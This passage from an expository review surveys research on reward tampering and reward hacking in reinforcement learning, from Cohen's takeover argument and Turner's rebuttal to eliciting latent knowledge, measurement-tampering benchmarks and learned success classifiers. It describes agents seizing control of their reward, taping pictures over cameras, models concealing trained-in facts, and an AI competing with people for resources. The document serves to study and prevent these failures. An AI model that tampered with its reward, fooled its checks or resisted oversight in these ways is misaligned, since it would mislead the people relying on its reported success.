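Cohen and his co-authors go much further, arguing that once the agent controls the reward signal, the remaining threat to its reward is that someone might take that control away, and it can always use more resources to reduce that risk. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the predicted result as a competition for energy that leaves people with none for growing food.

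In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen considers how each of the paper's six assumptions might fail. The first four concern whether the agent would interfere with its reward, and the last two concern whether it could.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | A way it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person | It has no hypotheses about the source of reward, because it isn't trying to get reward |
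| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly | Its training keeps it close to imitating people |
| It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that the signal is what counts | It has only ever seen chess boards, so a world containing a computer is a needlessly complicated explanation |
| Testing the two hypotheses is cheap | It cares only about the near future, so time spent on tests is expensive |
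| It can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out | Designers seal it in a room with its operator until the attempt is over |
| It can beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win | Nobody ever builds an agent this capable |

Cohen expects few developers to choose such designs unless a law requires it, because the useful agents are those that plan far ahead in the real world. He adds up his own estimates for each way of avoiding disaster and arrives at a risk of at least 39 per cent. That figure is a personal judgement and depends heavily on the last two assumptions. The ambiguity arises under much weaker assumptions and would matter even for an agent that could only cover its own camera.

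### Whether a learner comes to want reward

Alex Turner disputed the starting point of such arguments in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, a 2022 post on LessWrong. Reward, he argued, is a signal that changes a learner during training, and the learner need not end up wanting it. A basic training rule for policies has the form

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

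Here $\theta$ is the set of numbers that define the policy $\pi$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the last term is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The reward $R$ only sets the size of the change. If the robot never covers its camera during training, no update directly reinforces covering it, however much reward that would have brought. The robot might end up aiming for parcels on shelves or for the label "14", or following habits that don't amount to a goal.

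A robot that aims to put parcels on shelves would have a reason to avoid tampering, because the resulting reward would retrain it to pursue something else. Turner accepts that a learner could come to seek reward, depending on how training goes. The argument also doesn't rule out the robot learning to leave parcels on the trolley. Once the robot has left one there and received the reward, the formula makes it more likely to do so again, whatever it was aiming for.

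In his essay, Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to treat the score as evidence of what counts as success and act to raise it, which he considers the same as trying to get reward. He argues that an agent that has found this strategy would find it useful elsewhere too.

Cohen also rejects the comparison with people, who mostly don't try to stimulate their own reward circuits. He says people are not pure reinforcement learners because they have innate drives. This objection partly misses the argument he is attacking, which allows for innate reward circuits. The disagreement is about whether genes can also specify learned concepts, such as death, as things to want or fear.

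The video-game example shows that some tasks can't be done well without learning what produces reward, but the agent in that example sees its score and uses it to choose its next action. Many systems never observe their reward. The training program uses it only to adjust their policy, and stops doing so when training ends. Cohen's argument therefore applies most directly to agents that keep observing rewards and learning from them while they work.

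### Removing the reason to tamper

A designer can choose how an agent evaluates its plans, even if the agent does plan to get reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways an agent could interfere with its reward. The delivery robot could rewrite the program that checks its camera image so that the program always returns 1, or it could tape a picture of a full shelf over the lens. Leaving a parcel on the trolley is neither, because the program and the camera work as usual and the test is wrong about that case.

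For the first kind of tampering, they develop an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed in 2007. A standard agent planning at time $k$ adds up the rewards it will receive in future. These depend on whatever reward function $\Theta_t$ is in place at each later time $t$. The alternative is to evaluate every future state with the present function, $\Theta_k$:

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

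Suppose the robot considers rewriting its program and leaving the parcel at the gate. The rewritten program would give that outcome the maximum score, but the present one gives it 0, so the plan isn't worth carrying out.

The new rule can give an agent a reason to protect its present reward function, even when that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want diamonds, but the agent's reward function starts out favouring rocks. The agent gets the correct function if it visits a user's square. It can also change the function's settings on its own by stepping on other squares.

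| Design | Behaviour on the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets rocks and diamonds both to +1, then collects both |
| Uses its present function, and expects any new function to change its later choices | Avoids the user and leaves the settings alone |
| Uses its present function, and plans as if that function will always guide it | Neither avoids the user nor changes the settings |
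| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what people want | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The design in the third row makes an agent easy to correct, but gives it no reason to protect its reward function from accidents or to prepare for a change of task. An agent with the last design does prepare for such a change, provided it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. However, the designer has to specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to what people want. If that specification is wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction.

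Among other things, the proofs also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the robot's program, the robot might change its program to convince them that it would cooperate.

The robot could still tape a picture over its lens, because its current program would give that picture the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, much as Hibbard had proposed, but accept that this works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs accurately. Alternatively, the reward function could take in every past action and observation. In a small, known world, it could then reward only the exact sequence of moves that does the job, but programming those moves directly would be easier. Amodei, Olah and colleagues had likewise noted in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*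 (2016) that a correct reward based on actions and observations always exists but is often too complicated to use.

Cohen's harsher essay argues that an agent using its present reward function would still take control of its observations, perhaps by building other agents to help. In Cohen's view, the proposed remedy needs a perfect model of the world, which designers can't write. Everitt and colleagues mean a model that the agent learns, so the disagreement is about whether anyone could understand such a model well enough to identify what represents the parcel in it.

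### When a proxy is safe to optimise

The arguments so far concern an agent that interferes with its test. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a more general question: can optimising an imperfect reward, a *proxy*, ever make the true result worse? They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

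$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

$J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards under the two reward functions. The functions are *unhackable* if no change of policy that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that decides which rooms of a house to clean:

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Example of a reversal |
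|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic beats the other two rooms on the proxy, 1 to 0, but loses on the true reward, 1 to 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom beat the kitchen on the proxy, 2 to 1, but lose on the true reward, 2.5 to 3 |

Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is therefore harmless in the first row, but only if the robot can't choose at random whether to clean a room. If it can, a policy that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected score of 0.5 on both measures. A policy that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The two measures rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable.

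Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens almost everywhere. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. If two rewards weight these counts differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one total and lower the other. A set of policies that allows small changes in every direction will include such a change. In that case, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same total.

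Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because small changes to the policy are still possible in every direction.

The theorem allows useful proxies when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this exception, showing that it fails if all the policies' counts lie on a single line. Every reward then either ranks all the policies equal or ranks them in order along the line, in one direction or the other. Two rewards that don't rank all the policies equal must therefore either agree completely or be hackable.

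The same paper extends the result from wrong rewards to wrong predictions. Even with a perfect success test, the robot may prefer a short cut that is worse in reality if its planning model leaves out a slippery floor. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and the conditions that make unhackable rewards possible on finite sets don't guarantee a safe model. The paper does find a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while avoiding a weaker form of the problem.

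Both results show only that a bad reversal exists, not that training will find one. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts harmless cases, where the true reward is high and the proxy is low. For example, a dishwashing reward would give a robot no credit for solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot is unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes.

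*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, defines reward hacking more narrowly. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a *base policy*, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. Suppose the base policy is the robot's present one, which puts 60 parcels in 100 on the shelf and 2 on the trolley, and fails to deliver the rest. The image test is right about 98 of them, a correlation of about 0.96. A robot trained on that test would be reward hacking if it left every parcel on the trolley, but not if it put 70 on the shelf and 30 on the trolley, because 70 is more than the base policy's 60.

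This definition fits ordinary usage better and is easier to satisfy. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove, under the paper's assumptions, that the best policy for a proxy repaired with feedback does no worse than the starting policy. But under this definition, an overall improvement can hide many false positives.

### When the true test is rarely available

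Designers often use proxies because running the true test every time is impractical. A person could walk to shelf 14 and check, but not after each of a million practice deliveries. Amodei and colleagues proposed studying this problem as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward in only a small share of its attempts, chosen at random or at its own request, but its performance in all of them counts.

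The simplest method ignores the attempts without a reward, which makes learning very slow. On the route with twenty junctions, a robot that turns at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a person checks a random tenth of these attempts, the first rewarded success comes after about 10.5 million on average.

An agent that sees its reward on only some attempts can learn more by using the other attempts too. It might train a model to predict the missing rewards, or use those attempts to learn how the environment works. It could also learn which easily obtained signals predict the one that is harder to obtain, and when to trust them. A cleaning robot might find that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and that checking for visible dirt predicts the person's answer. Amodei and colleagues argued that such a robot would avoid hiding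 a mess under a rug, because this would break the link between the person's reaction and the real reward.

That depends on keeping the easily obtained signal out of the reward. Suppose a real attempt to deliver a parcel succeeds 90 per cent of the time, leaving the parcel on the trolley always passes the image test, and a person checks one delivery in ten.

| What earns a reward of 1 | Honest delivery | Trolley |
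|---|---|---|
| Passing the image test | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Passing the person's check | 0.09 | 0 |
| Passing either, with both rewards added | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Even though the person rarely checks, the check makes honest delivery the best policy. But adding the image test as a second source of reward makes the trolley the best policy again. The argument also assumes that the check can find the mess. If the person looks only at the camera image, checking more often won't help.

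In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that agents could learn Atari games and simulated robot tasks from human feedback on less than 1 per cent of their experience. People compared short video clips of the agents, and a reward model trained on these comparisons scored everything else the agents did. As Skalse and colleagues note, one robot exploited such a model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp.

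*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also suggested using hierarchy when human feedback is scarce. Only the top level would need feedback from people. Each level would then reward the one below it, as in the feudal hierarchies of the 1990s.

Amodei and colleagues warned in a footnote, however, that sub-agents may take actions that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may not serve the goals of the people in charge. Hierarchy therefore lets human judgement guide more decisions, but each lower level learns from a test that people may never have checked.

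### Asking the system what it knows

A robot that has learned a good model of the warehouse may represent that the parcel is on the trolley even when the camera image looks perfect. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, described the problem of extracting such information in a 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge*.

In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may represent the theft internally, since it has to predict the whole sequence of events, but the predicted video still appears to show the diamond in the vault.

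A natural solution is to train a second component, a *reporter*, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal state. People can supply correct answers only when they know what happened. Two reporters would do equally well on those examples:

- One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer.
- The other works out what a person would conclude from the video.

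The two reporters differ only when the video misleads people, and people can't label those examples. This is close to the ambiguity in Cohen's argument, where two hypotheses agree on all the data from before any interference. Training might favour the second reporter, because imitating a person could be easier than translating an unfamiliar representation. The center considered fixes such as penalising complicated reporters, but for each one it could describe a possible predictor for which training would still favour the second reporter.

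The main objection to this method is that it looks for a solution that works in the worst case, and real networks may be easier to read. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, which Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research published in 2023, turned a simpler version of the problem into an experiment. They built four sets of text examples, each with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. When all the measurements were positive, either the outcome had occurred or something had tampered with them. The detection methods had trustworthy labels only for easy examples without tampering. The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the four sets but left considerable room for improvement.

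Alex Mallen and colleagues got more encouraging results the same year. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The best type of classifier recovered 89 per cent of the gap in a standard measure of accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than its training examples. In a 2025 study by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, models trained to conceal a fact often revealed it when the researchers wrote the opening words of the answer.

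These experiments show that a model can contain recoverable information that contradicts its output. But in all of them, the researchers had created the error or the secret and knew the right answer. The center's problem concerns facts that nobody can check. For such facts, a classifier that predicts human opinion could look as good as one that reads the information in the model.

### Whether a means can become an end

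Even with a perfect success test, a system can also go wrong if it learns to value something that usually comes with success. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

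The end of the level was just where the coin happened to be, not a means of getting it. Another of their games is closer to the question of means and ends, because the agent got a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. The training levels had more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When tested on levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

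Temporal-difference learning suggests how this can happen. Suppose holding a key usually leads to opening a chest on the next move, for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding a key has a value of 0.9. If the learner has never held a key with no chests left, it may give that state a similar value, although the correct value is 0. With a step size of 0.5 and no later reward, further training would lower the value to 0.45, then 0.23, then 0.11. But these corrections stop when training ends, and they come slowly when feedback is sparse.

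A game-playing network that learns to "run right" may have only a habit, not a goal. Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) looked inside a related agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes, and found eleven parts of its network that tracked where the cheese was. They could partly steer the agent by changing those parts. The network therefore represented a target, although the agent also pursued other targets depending on the maze's layout. This is some evidence for Turner's view that training can produce goals other than reward.

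More varied training helps. In CoinRun, moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the agent skip it less often. Ordinary training maximises the average result, so a policy can do nearly as well as possible while ignoring such rare levels. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) studied training that concentrates instead on levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. They proved that goal misgeneralisation is impossible if training fully minimises the worst such shortfall. In simple grid worlds, methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. These methods still need at least some training levels where the coin isn't at the end.

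### Sub-goals that come with limits

John Wentworth and David Lorell took a more hopeful view of sub-goals in a 2025 LessWrong post, *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*. An agent wants a terminal goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Their example is someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, this person doesn't care if the oven melts. But on the way to buy cocoa, they avoid breaking the eggs or wrecking the oven, because they still need both for the cake.

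An instrumental goal therefore comes with unstated limits, because pursuing it must not make the rest of the plan harder. Agents with different final goals who share a kitchen benefit from many of the same limits, such as leaving the equipment in working order. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that it might be possible to build an AI system with only instrumental goals and no final goal. They hope that such a system would be easier to correct.

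One objection is that these limits protect only what the plan needs, so the baker has no reason to spare a neighbour's kitchen. Acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off are also useful for many different goals, and these are the behaviours that worry Cohen. And if the system has no final goal, something else has to determine which later tasks it should leave possible. A broad range of human projects might do this, but the designer would then have to specify that range.

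The limits also depend on the agent considering the rest of the plan. The baker protects the eggs because the same person is planning both the shopping and the baking. A sub-agent that is rewarded for fetching cocoa, whatever happens afterwards, has no reason to protect them. To train it to take care, we would have to make its reward depend on the state in which it leaves the kitchen. An option's reward works this way when its exit reward is the higher level's value of the state where the option stops.

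## Relabelled goals and learned tests of success, 2017 to 2026

A robot can expose a weak success test without planning to deceive anyone. Researchers who train robot arms have repeatedly run into weak tests while working on two practical difficulties. A robot that learns only from pass or fail almost never passes at first, and a robot that sees only camera images needs a test that is very hard to program by hand. *Relabelling* helps with the first difficulty by letting the robot learn more from a test the designer already has. For the second, researchers train the test itself on examples of success.

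### Storing a failure as a success

Suppose the delivery robot sets out for shelf 14 and leaves the parcel on shelf 12. The attempt has failed, but it is a perfectly good demonstration of how to reach shelf 12. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, built a training method on this observation. Their policy receives the goal as an input along with the state, so a single policy can aim for any shelf. Training goes like this:

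1. Pick a goal, run the policy and record every move.
2. Store each move with its reward under the original goal, which is 0 if the move achieves the goal and −1 otherwise.
3. Pick one or more states that the attempt did reach. Store the same moves again as if those states had been the goal, with the rewards recalculated.
4. Train the policy on a random sample of stored moves, then start again.

If the attempt took three moves, its rewards are −1, −1 and −1 for shelf 14, and −1, −1 and 0 for shelf 12. The second set is as accurate as the first, because the robot's movements have the same effects whatever its goal. The learning algorithm has to be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from moves made in pursuit of a different goal.

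Relabelling let a standard algorithm solve much larger versions of a toy problem. The state is a row of bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has to match a randomly chosen row. The algorithm alone solved rows of up to 13 bits (8,192 possible settings), but with relabelling it solved rows of 50 bits (more than a quadrillion).

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 centimetres of the target, or 20 for the puck. Without relabelling, the learning algorithm solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states brought some progress on the puck task but on neither box task. With relabelling, the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly.

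For the two box tasks, it was enough to use the state at the end of each attempt as the substitute goal. The puck task needed four or eight substitute goals for each move, taken from states later in the same attempt. Using more than eight made the results worse, because too few of the stored moves then kept their original goal.

Learning to lift was harder to start, because an arm that never lifts the box produces no failed attempts with the box in the air to relabel. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore began half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. They later found they could skip this if some of the targets were on the table.

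They also replaced the pass-or-fail reward with several simple rewards based on distance, and the arm learned none of the tasks, with or without relabelling. One likely reason is that these rewards differ from the condition that counts as success. Another is that they penalise moving the box the wrong way, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two attempts out of five. The simulator had supplied the box's exact position, but the real robot had to rely on another network's estimate from camera images. After the policy was retrained with random errors of about a centimetre added to its observations, it succeeded in all five attempts. Five attempts is a very small sample, but the improvement is consistent with small position errors having caused the earlier failures.

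### When two states count as the same

Relabelling depends on the function described earlier, which turns a state into an achieved goal, and on the tolerance for how closely that goal must match the desired one. For the arm, the function returns the object's coordinates. Andrychowicz and colleagues say that assuming such a function exists is not very restrictive. That is reasonable when a simulator supplies exact coordinates, but much less so when the state comes from a camera.

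If the robot leaves the parcel on the trolley but its software classifies the image as "shelf 14", relabelling stores the failed delivery as a success at shelf 14. When the goals are themselves images, the designer also needs to define how alike two images must be to count as a match, because two photographs of the same shelf never match pixel for pixel.

Even a simple observation can be the wrong description of a goal. In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) let an agent practise reaching any observation it might make, without external reward. In one experiment, a simulated car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Each observation gives the car's position and velocity, but the task is only to get past a certain position, at any velocity. Testing for a match with one observation therefore misses many valid ways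 to finish. It could also end an attempt too early if the designer describes the goal badly. Åström and colleagues plan to use ranges instead of exact points. An ordinary learner given the true reward reached the harder of two hills in only two of eight runs, so the goal format wasn't the only difficulty.

A learned measure of similarity is another option. It is part of the method that Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, propose for systems that simply imitate their own relabelled attempts. They object that such systems learn only half of the lesson. An attempt that sets out for B and ends at C shows one way to reach C, but it also shows that the same moves are a poor way to reach B. (Hindsight experience replay keeps this information, because it stores every attempt under its original goal as well.)

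To use the other half, an agent has to judge how far C is from B. Zhang and colleagues train a similarity function on the agent's own history to estimate whether two states are close together in time. If an attempt ends in a state that the function rates as unlike the original goal, training lowers the estimated chance that the attempt's moves lead to that goal, with most weight on the last moves. They report that the method matched or beat leading relabelling methods on a range of tasks. But an attempt can end a few steps from the goal without reaching it. A parcel on the trolley may be one arm movement from the shelf, so the function could rate the two positions as nearly identical.

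Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, got their measure of distance from people. Remote workers looked at two states and chose the one closer to the goal. From these answers, the system learned a distance $d$ such that the probability of someone choosing state $i$ over state $j$ is

$$\frac{e^{-d_i}}{e^{-d_i}+e^{-d_j}}.$$

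With distances of 1 and 2, for example, people should choose the nearer state about 73 per cent of the time.

The robot uses this distance only to decide where to explore. It looks for states it can probably reach from its current position and prefers those with a short estimated distance to the goal. The policy itself learns from relabelled attempts, so a mistaken estimate may send the robot somewhere useless but doesn't put a false success into the training data. The system still needs a success test, but only to detect when the robot has reached the goal and should head back to its starting point.

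### Turning photographs into a reward

Most people can tell from a clear photograph whether a parcel is on a shelf, even if they couldn't write a program to check. The obvious way to use this ability is to collect photographs of successes and failures and train a *classifier*, a network that outputs the probability $p$ that an image shows a success. The reward is then $\log p$, which is −4.6 when $p$ is 1 per cent, −0.7 when it is 50 per cent and −0.01 when it is 99 per cent. Since $p$ often rises gradually as the robot approaches its goal, this reward can also provide some of the guidance that designers otherwise add by shaping.

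Training a policy on this reward also favours images that score well for the wrong reason. Suppose every success photograph has a brown patch in the upper half, and every failure photograph shows the parcel on the floor. A robot that holds the parcel up in front of the lens may score 99 per cent. Testing the classifier on held-out photographs from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of them shows a parcel held up to the lens.

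Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, responded by training the classifier and the policy in alternation. People supply only examples of success. The policy runs, the classifier learns to distinguish the states the policy reaches from those examples, and the policy then trains on the updated reward. If the robot finds a way to get rewarded without succeeding, images of that behaviour enter the next round of training as failures.

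This might seem self-defeating, because a robot that really succeeds will also have its successes counted as failures. Suppose the classifier sees equal numbers of examples and of the policy's own images. Its best possible output for a given kind of image is

$$\frac{e}{e+q},$$

where $e$ is that kind's share of the examples and $q$ is its share of the policy's images. A trick that never appears in the examples has an $e$ of 0, so its rating falls to 0 however often the robot uses it. If all the examples show the parcel on the shelf, that image gets 0.91 when it makes up a tenth of the policy's images and 0.5 when it makes up all of them. Real success loses some of its rating but stays well ahead of the trick. The actual method also builds the policy's own action probabilities into the classifier's formula. In theory, this lets it recover the true probability of success once training has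 settled.

Fu and colleagues compared the method with a fixed classifier, whose failure examples came from a robot moving at random, and with a correct pass-or-fail signal. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs, so lower is better:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Classifier updated with the policy's states | Correct pass-or-fail signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a small maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
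| Walking on four legs to a goal 3 metres away | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object with an arm | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the walking robot barely got closer to its goal. More surprisingly, the updated classifier beat the correct signal in two of the three tasks. The correct signal is 0 everywhere outside the goal area, while the learned probability rises as the agent approaches it. An approximate test can therefore be easier to learn from than a perfect one, although results on the walking task varied widely between runs.

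This method can correct a classifier that misclassifies an image, but retraining cannot make it distinguish the trolley from the shelf if they look the same in the camera's images.

### Once, always or at a particular moment

Fu and colleagues also let the designer choose whether the goal must hold at every step, at one specified step, or at least once before the attempt ends. This choice settles the earlier question of whether a delivery counts if the parcel slides off after a minute.

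Whether a robot must succeed at every step or only once changes what it learns. In one test, a simulated arm had to throw a block to a target. When the block had to be close to the target at every step, its closest approach averaged 0.36. When being close once was enough, its closest approach averaged 0.25, although the average distance over the attempt was about the same.

The "at least once" version doesn't require anyone to observe the success, only to estimate its probability. That suits a vacuum cleaner, which never gets a direct signal that the room is clean. If $p_t$ is the probability of success at step $t$, the probability of at least one success from then on, in a world where actions always have the same result, is

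$$B_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\,B_{t+1}.$$

This treats every step as a fresh chance of success. Suppose the robot's camera image is ambiguous and gives $p = 0.5$, because the parcel could equally well be on the shelf or the trolley. After two steps without moving, the formula gives 0.75, and after ten it gives 0.999, although the parcel hasn't moved and the robot has learned nothing. A designer who uses this version with a learned classifier therefore has to make sure that the uncertainty is about what will happen, not about what the camera can see.

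### Asking a person about the best-looking images

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), the robot shows a person an image at fixed intervals and asks whether it shows a success. The image is the one that the classifier has rated highest since the previous query. The image and answer are then added to the classifier's training data.

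Singh and colleagues found that it didn't work very well to request labels for the images where the classifier was least certain, which is a common approach when labels are hard to get. They only needed a classifier that the policy couldn't exploit, not one that was accurate everywhere. Because the policy is trained to get high ratings, its false successes will be among the images that the classifier rates highly, so those are the ones to check.

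They tested this on a real robot arm, which had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into a gap on a shelf. Each task started with 80 images of success. The table gives success rates over ten trials:

| Method | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy's own images as failures | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions to a person | 60% | 100% | 0% |
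| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Learning each task took one and a half to four hours and 25 to 75 questions, at most about one every 250 steps. The two remedies complement each other. Using the policy's images as failures deals with tricks automatically, but the classifier then needs many successes to avoid memorising the ones it has; earlier versions had used tens of thousands for images. The person's answers add new successes as the robot finds them.

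The results are strong evidence against using a fixed classifier as the reward, at least one trained on so few examples. They are weaker evidence that the combined method is reliable, because a policy with an 80% success rate would still succeed in all ten trials about 11% of the time.

A learned test can have advantages over a single goal image or a hand-written reward. On the bookshelf, the robot usually chose the nearest gap because the examples of success included more than one position, whereas a single goal image would have accepted only one. For the cloth, Singh and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward based on the gripper's distance from its final position. The gripper went straight there, but the cloth didn't end up draped over the box.

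As in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, the learned test could be easier to learn from than a correct one. On a simulated door-opening task, the combined method succeeded nearly every time, while training with the correct pass-or-fail signal failed in almost every run. Singh and colleagues had smoothed the classifier's output by training the classifier on blends of images. A blend of 70 per cent success and 30 per cent failure, for instance, has a target of 0.7. This helps to replace a sharp boundary between failure and success with a gradual change in reward that the policy can follow.

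### Success as a question about a video

A classifier trained to recognise when a mug is on a coaster is no use for judging whether a book is on a shelf. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, wanted one detector for many tasks, so they started from Flamingo, a network that takes images and text and produces text. They gave it a short video clip and a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?", and it answered yes or no. Language models that judge computer tasks now answer much the same kind of question.

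The detector was trained on attempts in which people had marked the moment of success. Each attempt was cut into clips of about seven seconds, and a clip was labelled a success if it ended in a successful state. For a simulated household, about 547,000 attempts yielded 1.4 million clips.

The detector beat purpose-built ones when the wording of the task, the camera angle or the surrounding objects differed from those in training. It performed less well on everyday videos filmed by people. The detector used a small version of Flamingo, which is now an old model, so these results are best read as an early demonstration that general training helps a success test work under new conditions.

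The rule for combining clips also affects how often an attempt is misjudged. For the robot, Du and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the first clip showed a failure and the last a success. This avoids crediting the robot with a gear that was already in place. In the household, some tasks depended on behaviour at any point in the attempt, so one successful clip was enough. Under this second rule, false successes become more likely as the number of clips grows. If the detector wrongly passes 5 per cent of failed clips and its errors are independent, it will pass about 40 per cent of ten-clip attempts that contain no success.

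### When most passes are false

Du and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a detector's accuracy on successes and on failures. This is sensible for comparing detectors when one outcome is much more common than the other. But a detector with high balanced accuracy can still be wrong about most of the attempts it passes.

Suppose a detector passes 95 per cent of successes and 5 per cent of failures, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 95 per cent. The delivery robot is still learning and succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed, and the detector passes 95 of them. The other 9,900 fail, but the detector passes 495 of those too. Only 95 of the 590 attempts it passes, or about 16 per cent, are real successes.

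The general formula, for a success rate $s$, a detection rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, is

$$\text{share of passes that are real} = \frac{st}{st+(1-s)f}.$$

With the same detector, the result depends heavily on how good the robot already is:

| Attempts that succeed | Passes that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |

A learned test is therefore least reliable at the start of training, when the robot depends on it most. Catching every success would raise the share of reported successes that are real only from 16 to 17 per cent, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 66 per cent. For a robot that rarely succeeds, a designer should usually accept a test that misses some successes if it mistakes far fewer failures for successes.

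It makes sense to ask a person about highly rated images because checking them finds more false positives. With the same numbers, checking 75 of the 10,000 attempts at random would find about 4 false positives, while checking 75 of the passes would find about 63.

A second test can also help if it makes different mistakes. If the robot has to pass two tests with these error rates and their errors are independent, 78 per cent of its passes are real. A second camera at the side of the shelf might provide that independence, but running the same detector twice on the same image wouldn't, because a parcel on the trolley would cause the same error both times.

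Relabelling avoids the problem when the rule for matching states is exact. The robot may reach shelf 14 only once in a thousand attempts, but every attempt reaches some state, and the stored record of that state is correct.

These figures assume that the false positive rate stays at 5 per cent. Researchers usually measure it on a fixed collection of attempts, but a policy in training soon behaves differently. Suppose the robot discovers the trolley and leaves the parcel there in half of its failed attempts, and the detector passes all of those. The same detector now passes more than half of all failures, and fewer than 2 per cent of its passes are real successes. The useful error rate is therefore the one measured on attempts by the policy trained against the detector.

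### Stopping when the belief is narrow enough

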